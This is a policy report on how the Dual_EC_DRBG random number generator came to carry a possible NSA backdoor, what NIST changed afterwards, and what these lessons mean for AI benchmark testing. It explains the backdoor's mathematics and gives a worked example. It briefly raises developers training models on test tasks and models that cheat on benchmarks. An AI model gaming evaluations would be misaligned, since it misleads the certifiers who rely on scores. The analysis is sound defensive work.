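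Computers have little true randomness to draw on. A generator therefore takes a small amount from unpredictable events in the machine and uses it to calculate as many numbers as the software needs. Because the numbers are calculated, anyone who learns the generator's internal state can predict the next ones, at least until the generator takes in fresh randomness.

Some of a random number generator's output is public by design. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, each side sends the other a random number that anyone on the network can read. The website's server may then use the next numbers from the same generator to make a secret key. If the generator is safe, nobody can use the public numbers to work out the secret ones.

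### The algorithm and its possible backdoor

Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, which here means the set of points (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a large prime. A fixed rule for adding two points gives another point on the curve. Adding s copies of a point P gives a point written sP. Computers can calculate sP quickly even when s is very large, but on a well-chosen curve nobody knows a practical way to find s from P and sP.

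The algorithm has two fixed public points, P and Q, and a secret state s. Project Bullrun's *Description of Dual EC* sets out the steps. If x(…) stands for the x-coordinate of a point, the generator first updates its state and then computes a raw output:

s₁ = x(s₀P)

r₁ = x(s₁Q)

In the most common version, r₁ has 256 bits. The generator drops the first 16 and outputs the other 240. For the next block, it computes s₂ = x(s₁P) and r₂ = x(s₂Q), and so on.

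Because of the way these curves work, P is always some multiple of Q, so there is a number d for which P = dQ. For an outsider, finding d is impractical. But a designer who picks a secret number e and sets Q = eP can easily calculate d from e. Suppose this designer sees r₁ and reconstructs the point it came from, R = s₁Q. Multiplying R by d gives:

dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

The x-coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the generator's next state. The designer can now compute the output that follows.

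The 16 missing bits add little difficulty for the designer. According to Project Bullrun's *The basic back door*, only about half of the 65,536 possible values belong to points on the curve, so the designer has about 32,768 candidates to try and can check each one by comparing the output it predicts with the actual next block. Every x-coordinate belongs to two points, R and −R, but the designer can use either because both lead to the same next state.

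The attack also works on a toy curve, y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17. The multiples of the point P = (5, 1) repeat after 19 steps. The designer picks e = 7, which makes Q = 7P = (0, 6). That gives d = 11, because 7 × 11 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 19. If the user's state is 10, the generator outputs the x-coordinate of 10Q, which is 16. The designer finds a point with that x-coordinate, (16, 4), and multiplies it by 11 to get (7, 11). The x-coordinate of this point, 7, is the user's next state, so the designer can predict the next output, 13. Anyone could find d on this curve by trying all 18 values, but there are about 2²⁵⁶ possible values on the real curve.

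In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe how they and other researchers attacked secure web connections. Nobody outside the NSA is known to have the real d, so the team replaced P and Q in several software libraries with points whose d it had chosen. With 16 processors, the team needed at most about 2.4 seconds to break a connection that used the C version of BSAFE, a library from RSA Security. The Java version took up to 64 minutes because it revealed less output at a time, so the team had to guess 32 missing bits instead of 16.

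### Drafting the standard

NIST wanted new random number generators because it had approved only a few, and *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) notes that those had known design weaknesses. X9, an American standards committee for the financial industry, had begun work on a standard called X9.82 around 1998. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who joined the work in 2003, recalls in his December 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, that the project made little progress at first and eventually became mainly a US government effort.

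In 2005 NIST began its own publication, SP 800-90, in parallel with X9's work. It had good reasons. X9 was slow, its documents weren't available to the public, and its process didn't suit NIST's module validation programme. But the same people from NIST and the NSA wrote both documents, and much of the text was the same.

SP 800-90 contained four generators. The NSA contributed two, including Dual_EC_DRBG, and NIST contributed the other two. In *Where does Dual EC come from?*, Project Bullrun found no author for Dual_EC_DRBG in the published standards. Don Johnson of the company Entrust presented it at a NIST workshop in July 2004. He claimed in his slides that it provided "increased assurance", which was supposed to make up for its being very slow.

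The algorithm reached an international standard even sooner, in 2005. Two years earlier, according to Bernstein and colleagues, 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved an ISO draft on random number generation that didn't include it. The United States objected to the whole document and sent a 153-page replacement based on X9.82, which included Dual_EC_DRBG with the same points P and Q. A buyer could later find the algorithm in three standards and mistake them for three independent endorsements, although all three got it from the same American draft.

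### Warnings before publication

In October 2004 Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". That private key is the secret number that opens the backdoor. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected another way to generate Q and had not allowed Johnson to discuss it publicly. That method would have made it much harder for the designers to know the secret number. Kelsey wrote in 2014 about not understanding at the time why this mattered.

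In January 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, applied for a patent that described both the backdoor and ways to prevent it. The US patent office referred the application to the Defense Department for a security review that spring, and Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA knew about the backdoor by April 2005. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the problem to the X9 group the same year. An archived timeline of Dual EC DRBG traces the general technique to a paper that Adam Young and Moti Yung presented in 1997.

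The NSA told the group that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way". It also wanted existing devices that used those points to be eligible for validation. NIST and X9 responded by adding an optional method for generating new points. A user puts a random seed through a one-way function to get a point, and others can check that the point came from that seed. Nobody can choose a secret number first and then find a seed that produces the matching point.

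But SP 800-90 advised users to keep the original points and didn't explain why anyone might want different ones. A product also had to include the original points to pass validation. A vendor that generated its own would have done extra work for no commercial benefit. Kelsey wrote in the 2013 slides that, as far as NIST knew, nobody had generated their own points.

The other warning was that the generator's output was biased. Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent NIST a paper in March 2006 showing that the output wasn't quite random, and in May Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko published a stronger attack. The bias arises because the generator drops too few bits from each raw value. Each 240-bit output can come from about half of the 65,536 raw values that share those bits, but the exact number varies. If each raw value's chance of being usable is like a coin toss, the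 number typically differs from the average of 32,768 by about 128, which makes some outputs about 0.4% more likely than others.

The bias is a small flaw in practice, but it broke NIST's own requirements for random number generators. Dropping 128 bits instead of 16 would have reduced the bias to almost nothing. It would also have left anyone using the backdoor with about 2¹²⁷ candidate points, far too many to try. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, suggests in his report for the VCAT that this may be why the NSA argued that the bias didn't need fixing. He found that NIST had simply accepted the NSA's assertion.

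Gjøsteen's paper had arrived after the 1 February deadline for comments. But NIST acted on other late comments, including one from Johnson dated 31 March, and was still editing the text in May. It published SP 800-90 in June 2006 without correcting the bias.

### From public warning to withdrawal

NIST revised the algorithm in March 2007. In the original version, a user could mix extra input into the state before each request for random numbers, and this often blocked the attack by accident. The revision added one more state update after each request, which made the backdoor usable again as long as the attacker could guess the extra input. The official purpose was to protect earlier numbers if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler and faster change would have done this without repairing the backdoor.

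Ferguson and a Microsoft colleague, Dan Shumow, described the possible backdoor at a major cryptography conference in August 2007. That November, the security writer Bruce Schneier advised readers of *Wired* not to use the algorithm under any circumstances. NIST replied in a letter that it would not withdraw the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers.

After this, most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use Dual_EC_DRBG, but RSA Security made it the default generator in its BSAFE library. Developers who didn't change the library's settings got it automatically. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that included this default.

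On 5 September 2013, the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported that NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden described a programme to weaken commercial encryption. The *Times* didn't name Dual_EC_DRBG in its first article but made clear that it meant that algorithm (Kostyuk and Landau, *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, 2022). Within days NIST strongly recommended against using the algorithm and reopened the standard, by then called SP 800-90A, for public comment. NIST removed the algorithm from a draft revision in April 2014, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. It published the final revision in June 2015.

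By then the algorithm was in many certified products. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) reported that 66 of 401 validated implementations of the standard's generators included it, and that six of those 66 offered no other generator. NIST staff told the 2014 review that over 50 validated modules implemented it, but that this didn't mean security products widely used it. At least one validated module, a version of the free OpenSSL library, probably never used it. Its self-test failed every time the library was set to use Dual_EC_DRBG, so its certificate hadn't established that the generator worked.

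### Evidence about intent

The documents establish that the NSA supplied the algorithm and the points. Anyone who had generated the points in the simplest way would have had the key to the backdoor, and Johnson's email shows that the NSA rejected a safer way of choosing Q. One aim in the leaked papers was to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies".

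It remains an allegation that the NSA kept the key and pushed the algorithm into standards so that it could use the key. Most of the experts who reviewed the case for the VCAT and discussed this point found it likely. Ronald Rivest, an MIT cryptographer who helped invent the widely used RSA encryption method, concluded that the standard "almost certainly" contains a backdoor for the NSA. Felten thought it highly likely. But Steven Lipner of Microsoft, who wrote as a security specialist and not as a cryptographer, saw no clear sign in NIST's account that either agency had deliberately weakened the algorithm.

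Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave a more innocent explanation in a 2014 talk. He said the agency itself wanted to use Dual_EC_DRBG, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and was happy for others to use their own points. That could explain why the algorithm was in the standard, but not why the NSA stopped Johnson from discussing a safer Q or why it would pay RSA to make the algorithm a default. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on either question.

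Together, the email, the unfixed bias and the leaked programme make a deliberate backdoor much more likely than an accident, though none of this evidence is conclusive. The NSA could prove it had the key by publishing d, but it has no reason to. It isn't publicly known whether anyone ever used the backdoor to read real messages.

NIST's role is less clear. Felten believed that its staff had honestly thought there was no backdoor. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, found NIST negligent but wrote that he had too little information to decide whether it had been complicit. He also couldn't rule out that the NSA had pressured NIST's staff or managers. The reviewers worked quickly and mostly from NIST's presentations. NIST was still clearing its internal documents for release, and the NSA was reviewing its correspondence with NIST. Ellen Richey of Visa, another reviewer, found NIST's explanation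 plausible but noted that the panel had seen no original documents apart from legal ones.

Even a backdoor meant only for the NSA would have put users at risk from others. Rivest called the design "custom" because only someone with the secret number could exploit it, but a spy or a criminal could steal that number. Felten therefore rejected the argument that such a backdoor leaves users just as safe from everyone else.

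### The causes NIST gave

NIST's director asked the VCAT for a review in February 2014, and the committee appointed seven outside experts. Each wrote a separate report because the law on federal advisory committees didn't allow the panel to issue a joint one. In July the VCAT concluded that NIST had reconstructed the events in good faith, as thoroughly as the records and time allowed. It told NIST to hire more cryptographers, work more openly and make sure it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST then changed several of its rules.

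*Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, a 2015 presentation by Kelsey, lists the causes that NIST had given the panel, including its reliance on the NSA for expertise it lacked. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves then, according to Felten, and its staff were dividing their time among many projects. In an internal draft of X9.82, Kelsey wrote "here's the limit of my competence" next to a passage on elliptic curves and asked for help from "one of the NSA guys" or two other people. The law required NIST to consult the NSA but not to accept its advice.

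Another cause was an insular editing committee that ignored or played down outside criticism. Outsiders had little access to X9's early drafts, so few independent cryptographers could comment on them. Felten points out that committees like X9 work by compromise and often accept a proposal that has one determined supporter and seems harmless. NIST was supposed to exercise its own judgement when it wrote SP 800-90, but it copied too much of X9's text without reconsidering it.

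Dual_EC_DRBG had an advocate on the committee, and it also had existing users. NIST told the panel that it hadn't changed the algorithm more because the Defense Department was already using it. Preneel found this a very weak argument. Two devices don't need the same random number generator to communicate, so NIST could have recommended new points to everyone else without breaking existing devices. Existing use could at most justify allowing the original points, but NIST required every vendor that wanted a certificate to use them.

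Finally, NIST kept poor records. Participants raised both problems several times, but Lipner found no clear record that NIST had considered and resolved each comment. Authors managed their documents in different ways, and old drafts and meeting notes were often hard to find. This made it easier to overlook a warning and later made it harder for NIST to show why it had acted as it did.

NIST's lack of expertise probably explains the least on its own. Outside cryptographers did the difficult analysis for free, and NIST had both of their main findings before it published the standard. NIST needed more specialists to judge the details, but it could have acted on the warnings without them.

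### The wrong question

As NIST's staff told the panel, they had asked whether they thought the algorithm had a backdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

NIST could judge whether anyone knew the secret number d only by deciding how far it trusted the NSA, because the generator's output looks the same either way. Even an honest NSA couldn't have proved that it had thrown the number away. In 2007 NIST wrote, correctly, that it had no evidence that anyone had the number, but it would have had no evidence even if someone did.

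Deciding whether to include an algorithm with a possible backdoor was much easier. NIST should have left Dual_EC_DRBG out even if it had put the chance of a backdoor at only 1%, because the public would have taken that risk for almost no benefit. The algorithm was biased and, by the estimate of Bernstein and colleagues, thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and SP 800-90 already had three other generators.

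NIST could also have removed the risk easily. Felten suggests a public ceremony to choose new points at random, or an extra one-way step at the end of the algorithm that would stop anyone from working back to the state. The extra step would have been safer than letting vendors choose their own points, because a dishonest vendor could plant its own backdoor. Felten adds that including the NSA's points would have been a mistake even if NIST had known the agency was innocent, because the appearance of a backdoor was enough to discourage people from using the standard.

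Developers choose the random number generator in an encrypted product, and few of the people who use the product know which one it is. Making Dual_EC_DRBG optional therefore gave most users little protection. Its place in the standard made it a respectable choice for developers. Without that, RSA would have had more trouble selling the US government a library that used it by default.

AI certifiers could make the same mistake. Suppose the company in the invented case had supplied the 100 cyberattack tasks itself. A certifier could ask whether the company had trained its model on them, but would probably never find out. It would do better to reject any score on tasks the company could have trained on, as long as someone else can write the tasks at a reasonable cost.

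Anyone can rule out this particular backdoor by checking that a point came from a public random procedure, but AI testers have no comparable way to prove that a model has never seen a task, or that the people who wrote a benchmark didn't favour one developer. A certifier that rejected every AI test someone could have compromised would have no tests left, so it has to weigh how likely and how harmful each weakness is, and start with the ones it can remove cheaply.

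AI testers may also get less help from outsiders. Kostyuk and Landau credit public vetting for how rarely people break approved cryptographic standards, and Gjøsteen found the bias by studying a published draft. Independent researchers can't examine the US government's cyber benchmark this way because it is classified. NIST has only a consulting role on that benchmark, whereas in 2006 it had the power to leave the NSA's algorithm out.

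## Rules that protect a standard from being weakened

After the VCAT's review, NIST rewrote its rules for developing cryptographic standards. It took public comments on two drafts and published the final rules in March 2016 as NISTIR 7977. In a separate report, NIST responded to each of the committee's recommendations. Most of the new rules address a specific failure in the Dual_EC_DRBG case, but someone determined to weaken a standard could still evade nearly all of them.

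### What NIST changed

Readers of the old standard couldn't find out who had designed Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST now promises to name the people who write its standards and to acknowledge any outside contribution that significantly affects the content. If another agency's employees designed an algorithm, NIST will name the agency, although the law keeps the names of some NSA staff secret. An agency could still hide its role by asking a friendly company to submit the design.

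NIST also has to describe where any constants in a new algorithm came from. This requirement would have drawn attention to the points P and Q, but a description doesn't prove how constants were generated, and the NSA's account of generating these two was too vague to settle the question. The VCAT wanted NIST to go further and generate new elliptic curves by a public process. NIST replied that it knew of no attacks on its existing curves and would first ask cryptographers whether it needed new ones.

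Under the new rules, NIST posts every comment on a draft, replies publicly and explains every substantive change to the text. It can still give a poor answer. For example, it could have repeated the NSA's view that the generator's bias didn't need fixing, but outside cryptographers would have seen the reasoning and could have challenged it. But the promise covers only comments sent in response to NIST's requests. Ferguson's warning went to X9, which has its own procedures, and Gjøsteen's paper arrived after the deadline. On a strict reading, NIST wouldn't have had to answer either one publicly.

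NIST treats the NSA's public comments like anyone else's. But staff from the two agencies also meet every month, and the law can stop NIST from publishing what it learns there. In that case, NIST says it will try to publish a meaningful summary. The procedure is lighter for Special Publications, which include standards for random number generators. People may get only 30 days to comment instead of 90, and the final text doesn't need the Commerce Secretary's approval.

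NIST told the VCAT that it was introducing more systematic record-keeping because poor records had made it hard to reconstruct why it had accepted the algorithm. Outsiders can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but when the documents concern joint work, both agencies normally review them first and can black out exempt passages.

NIST put an extra $6 million into cryptography and related computer security work in the 2015 budget year to rely less on the NSA's expertise. This safeguard can disappear without a rule change, because experts leave and budgets shrink. CyberScoop has reported staff losses in NIST's validation of cryptographic products.

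The VCAT also said that NIST must be able to reject the NSA's advice. NIST now says that it makes its own decisions, and it acknowledges a possible tension between strong cryptography and the missions of intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The law still requires it to consult the NSA. NIST promises not to "knowingly" conceal a weakness, but staff who believed the NSA in 2006 would have kept that promise. Permission to reject the NSA's advice is of little use to officials who lack the knowledge or confidence to disagree with it.

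Two of the promised checks seem to have lapsed or never started. NIST said it would review NISTIR 7977 at least every five years, but in May 2026 the newest item on its *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* page was still an announcement from March 2016. NIST also told the VCAT it was setting up an appeals mechanism for people who thought it had broken its own procedures, but the final rules don't mention one.

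### The post-quantum competition

NIST's remaining safeguard is the open competition, which it prefers when experts don't yet agree on the best approach. Unlike X9's small committee, a competition gives the designers of rival algorithms a strong reason to look for faults in one another's work.

A large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. In 2016 NIST announced a competition to find replacements, according to Physics World's *NIST publishes first set of finalized post-quantum encryption standards*. The following year it posted 69 complete submissions, and cryptographers broke 20 of them in the first round. NIST advanced 26 candidates to the second round in January 2019 and 15 to the third in July 2020, then chose four to standardise in July 2022. It explained its choices in public reports. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists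 six conferences on the candidates between 2018 and 2025.

Two of the breaks came very late. Rainbow, a digital signature scheme, was a third-round finalist when the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed in February 2022 that a laptop could recover a key in a weekend. SIKE, an encryption scheme, had withstood more than four years of public attack when NIST moved it into a fourth round in July 2022. Within weeks, two researchers in Belgium broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

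Neither scheme had become a standard, so the competition worked as intended. NIST (2024) issued the first three standards on 13 August 2024. Two computers can use ML-KEM to establish a shared secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures.

*Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) examined how well the competition filtered out weak designs. Daniel Bernstein, one of the cryptographers who had studied Dual_EC_DRBG, counted a submission as broken if its smallest version was known to be easier to break than AES-128, a widely used cipher. By late 2023, according to Bernstein, this was true of 48% of the 69 submissions, 25% of those that nobody had broken during the first round, and 36% of those NIST picked for the second round.

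NIST's picks therefore did worse than the first-round survivors as a whole. But Bernstein counted the original versions, so a design that its designers later repaired still counts as broken. Researchers also probably spent more time attacking the candidates that were still under consideration. The figures are better evidence that new designs often fail after experts approve them than that NIST chose badly.

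Attackers have since begun using AI. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recovered keys for two test instances of HAWK, a candidate in a later NIST competition for more signature schemes. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), this took a few hours on one server, and another team used GPT-5.6 to attack the scheme by a different route. CyberScoop reported that the weakness halved HAWK's effective key strength. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme.

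### Bernstein's objections

Bernstein is also the competition's most persistent critic. He had a stake in the outcome because he helped design both NTRU Prime, which lost, and SPHINCS+, which became SLH-DSA. Slashdot's *Mathematician Warns US Spies May Be Weakening Next-Gen Encryption* reports that he told *New Scientist* in 2023 that NIST was deliberately obscuring the extent of the NSA's involvement and had made errors in its security calculations. NIST denied this. Dustin Moody, who leads the project, said that there was no scientific certainty on the technical question and that NIST respected Bernstein's opinion but disagreed with it. Bernstein also sued for NIST's records, and some of what outsiders know about the selection comes from documents released during that case.

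The technical dispute is about Kyber-512, the smallest version of the algorithm that became ML-KEM. NIST had required that breaking any entry take at least as much computation as finding an AES-128 key, which it estimated at 2¹⁴³ basic operations. Kyber's designers made a preliminary estimate of 2¹⁵¹ for Kyber-512, but thought the true figure could be up to 2¹⁶ times lower, which would make it 2¹³⁵, or 1/256 of the minimum. Bernstein points to a later improvement in the attack that would lower the estimate by a factor of almost 2¹⁰, to just over 2¹⁴¹.

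Nobody could carry out either attack, because a machine doing a billion billion operations a second would take around 90 quadrillion years to complete 2¹⁴¹ of them. But NIST had set a pass mark and then accepted an entry whose range of uncertainty extended below it. As with the 25-task cyber test, nobody had decided in advance who should bear that uncertainty.

Critics also complained of inconsistency. NIST sorted entries into security categories, with category 1 matching a 128-bit AES key and category 3 a 192-bit one. In *NTRU Prime round3 official comment*, critics compared entries on a rough measure of the cost of attacking them. One entry claimed as category 1 had a value of 100, or 78% of 128, while one claimed as category 3 had 136, or 71% of 192. Ray Perlner of NIST had written in 2020 that the measure did indicate which designs had smaller security margins, but the critics objected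 that NIST had never defined how it related to the categories.

NIST posted that objection on its website, as its rules require, so anyone can read it. Publication didn't settle the argument. The competition had no independent judge who could settle it, and NISTIR 7977 leaves the final decision to NIST.

A newer dispute is about whether to keep older encryption as a backup. Bernstein argues on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that products should run the new algorithms on top of the old elliptic-curve encryption, because new software often has bugs and an attacker would then have to break both layers. Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Alleges NSA Is Pushing an End to Backup Algorithms* covers his October 2025 claim that the NSA wanted to drop the older layer. But Ivezic notes in *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026) that NIST has confirmed a route to certification for products that combine old and new key exchange.

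### NIST's statement of December 2026

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on module lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions on which certain problems seem very hard to solve. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results found by AI on such lattices, including a new quantum attack. It had shared them two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers.

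CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack doesn't threaten the NIST standards at present. Even against their smallest versions, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The result matters because, as the lattice's building blocks get larger, the attack gets harder much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security by adding more blocks of the same size, so this doesn't apply to them directly. But CIRG expects the attack to improve, and urged NIST to standardise a wider range of designs, even if some are less efficient.

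NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to move to those standards faster, and said that it and other cryptographers should urgently reconsider how long the older methods would remain adequate. The statement gives no technical analysis, but this matters less for the published results because CIRG had reached a similar view and shown its reasoning.

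But some results are unpublished. The day before, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office had said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that it wasn't clear whether this referred to Anthropic's research. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticises NIST for naming no algorithms and apparently not addressing the private disclosures, and adds that the most useful technical information has come from the NSA. NIST promised more than ten years ago to depend less on that agency, but the public is again using hints in NSA guidance to work out what is safe.

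NIST may have good reason for its silence. Details of a real weakness could help attackers before anyone has replaced the affected software, and Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. But NIST could still say, without helping attackers, whether it has seen the private findings, whether outside cryptographers are checking them and when it expects to publish more.

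### Comments on the AI testing draft

By contrast, when NIST requested comments on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft guide to benchmark testing, it said CAISI "does not plan to publish this feedback", although the emails might become public under disclosure rules. The comments described earlier are available because Princeton University researchers, the National Fair Housing Alliance and others posted their own.

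CAISI broke no promise, because NISTIR 7977 covers only cryptography. But suppose an AI company had told CAISI that repeated runs are too expensive, and the final guide was weaker on that point. Outsiders couldn't tell whether CAISI had been persuaded by a good argument, had given in to a company it depends on for access, or had changed its mind for another reason. They would also have no chance to reply before the final version. Relying on organisations to post their own letters probably wouldn't reveal awkward requests, because those that post them will be the ones that want publicity.

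Some commenters may speak more openly in private, for instance about how their own models cheat. NIST already handles this in cryptography by working out with the commenter which parts it can release. CAISI could do the same for the final version of AI 800-2 with little work. It would remove anything confidential from the comments it has, then post them with a short reply to each point.

### Safeguards for benchmarks

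Each of the cryptographic rules has a rough equivalent for an AI benchmark, along with a way round it.

| Cryptographic rule | Equivalent for a benchmark | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the authors and explain the constants | Disclose who wrote and funded each task, and which developers have seen it | A company pays the writers through a foundation |
| Publish comments and answer them | Post all comments on the choice of tasks and pass mark | A company makes its case in a meeting |
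| Keep records | Save every version of the tasks, scoring code and settings | Staff settle the important points by phone |
| Hold open competitions | Let rival teams attack one another's sample tasks | The organiser picks criteria that suit one team |
| Get outside review | Show the secret tasks to independent experts | The testing body picks reviewers who rarely object |
| Employ experts | Hire people who have built and broken such tests | AI companies hire them away |
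| Reject outside advice when necessary | Publish reasons for accepting tasks from an agency or company | Staff write the reasons after the decision |

A rule requiring disclosure of funding would be the easiest to start with. In the invented case, the health official would want to know if a third of the 100 cyber tasks came from a contractor that also works for the company. Tasks about biological weapons need more care, because publishing the names of the people who wrote them could make those people targets. The testing body could give the names only to its reviewers and publish just the writers' employers and funders.

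Outside review wouldn't need a new organisation either. The VCAT received an overview of CAISI's testing in March 2026, according to slides from NIST (2026). That was only a briefing, but the committee has already organised a review for cryptography and could appoint a similar panel for AI tests.

Benchmarks also need a few rules that matter less in cryptography. A cryptographer who breaks a famous algorithm becomes well known, whereas finding a wrong answer in a benchmark brings little reward, so a testing body could pay people to find faults. A 200-task benchmark costs $400,000 to write at $2,000 a task. If one task in ten is faulty and the body pays $1,000 for each confirmed fault, the rewards total $20,000, or 5% of the cost of writing the benchmark. For secret tasks, the body could limit this work to vetted people. It should also rescore every model after each correction, since a company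 would otherwise report only the faults that had hurt its own result.

The VCAT's panel recorded dissent partly by accident. Its members had to report separately, so readers can see that Rivest and Lipner disagreed about the backdoor. A joint report might have hidden the disagreement. Anyone who reviews an AI test, and anyone on the testing body's staff, should be able to attach a signed objection to the published result.

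NIST reviews its main cryptographic standards at least every five years. That would be too slow for AI, since a cyber benchmark from five years ago would predate ChatGPT. In *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025), Hugging Face recommended rules on when and how often organisations should re-evaluate their systems. A benchmark could expire after a year, or sooner if someone leaks the tasks or the best models solve nearly all of them.

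Cryptography offers a model for announcing an expiry date. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) identifies the standards that quantum computers threaten and the ones that should replace them. Under this plan, NIST will deprecate the older public-key methods after 2030, which gives users several years to prepare. People may still use deprecated methods, but at some risk. According to Soghoian, NIST decided to speed up the plan when it was only six weeks old, so a date can move if the evidence changes.

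A standard needs a withdrawal procedure as well as an expiry date, because someone may find a serious fault before it expires. Almost eight years passed between the public warning about Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007 and its final removal. A body could suspend an AI benchmark as soon as someone demonstrates a serious fault, tell everyone who relied on its scores, and decide within a month whether to repair or withdraw it. A company with a bad score would be tempted to allege faults to get the test suspended. To prevent that, the body could let failed results stand during the suspension and treat passes as unconfirmed. If the company's result of 12 turned out to come from a faulty test, the health ministry would plan as if the model might be above 20.

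### Weak points in the comparison

Cryptographers can usually agree on whether a scheme is broken. Whoever attacked HAWK could produce a working key, and anyone could check it. Some faults in benchmarks are just as clear, such as a scoring program that accepts an empty answer. But whether 100 short puzzles represent an attack on a hospital is a matter of judgement. A competition between benchmarks could end with every team convinced that the others' benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Such a competition would also have to be much faster than the post-quantum one, which took eight years to produce its first standards.

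A public random procedure can clear a cryptographic constant of suspicion, and a testing body could use a partial substitute for it. The body could write 1,000 tasks, add random text to each so that nobody can guess its contents, and publish the tasks' SHA-256 fingerprints. It would then name the time of a future broadcast from the NIST Randomness Beacon, a public service that broadcasts random values, and use that broadcast's value to choose 100 tasks. After retiring the tasks, it would publish them so that anyone could check the fingerprints and repeat the draw. This would prove that nobody had swapped tasks or picked those that suited a particular model, but not that the 1,000 tasks were good or that no developer had seen them.

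Secrecy is the hardest difference to deal with. NIST could publish ML-KEM in full and invite anyone to attack it for years, because its security depends on the user's key. Publishing a benchmark, however, gives developers the answers. If a testing body publishes only retired tasks, outsiders will find many of the faults after people have relied on the scores. For a benchmark of dangerous abilities, even the retired tasks may have to stay secret if they explain too clearly how to carry out an attack.

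## Money, staff and waiting times

Replacement tasks, outside reviewers and repeat tests all cost money. A testing body that can't afford them has to test less thoroughly or make people wait, and NIST has done both in other fields.

### What an evaluation costs

Most of the costs that testers publish are for running the models. In 2025, for example, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project, reported spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of AI agents across nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 a run, but a single attempt at a long cyber task can cost hundreds of dollars.

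Staff often cost more than computing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, puts the full cost of a technical expert in the US government at about $350,000 a year. In the invented case, suppose the laboratory runs each of the 100 cyber tasks three times at $200 a run, so computing costs $60,000. If five specialists spend six weeks preparing the set-up, fixing faults and reading transcripts, their time costs about $202,000 at that rate. Replacing a quarter of the tasks each year costs $50,000, or $5,000 per model if the laboratory tests ten models a year. The total for each model is about $267,000, about three quarters of it for staff.

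That balance depends on how long the model may work on each task. If the laboratory allows ten times as many tokens, the cost of computing rises to $600,000 and becomes the largest expense. AISI found that raising such limits changes both the ability it measures and how fast AI seems to be progressing, so the cheaper test may give the wrong result. When the company releases its next model, the laboratory can reuse most of the tasks but has to pay for nearly everything else again.

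IFP also estimated that it would cost CAISI at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

| Work | Cost per year ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | 10.2 |
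| Management, support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | about 32 |

A more limited centre, which would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would cost $26 million. IFP based its figures on conversations with evaluation organisations and on staffing at similar bodies. It campaigns for a larger CAISI, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its assumptions probably make the estimate too low. By its percentages, computing would take only about $6 million of the $84 million. It also expects new tests to last for many years before they need major updates, which seems optimistic because tasks leak and the best models soon solve most of them.

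The cost of secure facilities is the hardest to estimate because IFP's published breakdown doesn't separately list the closed networks and monitoring that cyber tests need.

### CAISI's budget

News reports put CAISI's budget at either $10 million or $15 million. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI work in fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), including $10 million for CAISI, according to a letter to Congress from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies (ARI, 2026). The centre also had a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Adding half of the loan to the $10 million from Congress gives $15 million. The loan covered only those two years, so $10 million is the better guide to what the centre can count on now.

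The administration requested much more money for CAISI in fiscal 2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the increase as $17.0 million, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives it as $16.1 million on top of an $11 million base, for a total of $27 million. The $0.9 million difference appears to be an inflation adjustment for NIST's whole AI programme, which *NIST Budget Update* counts as part of CAISI's increase.

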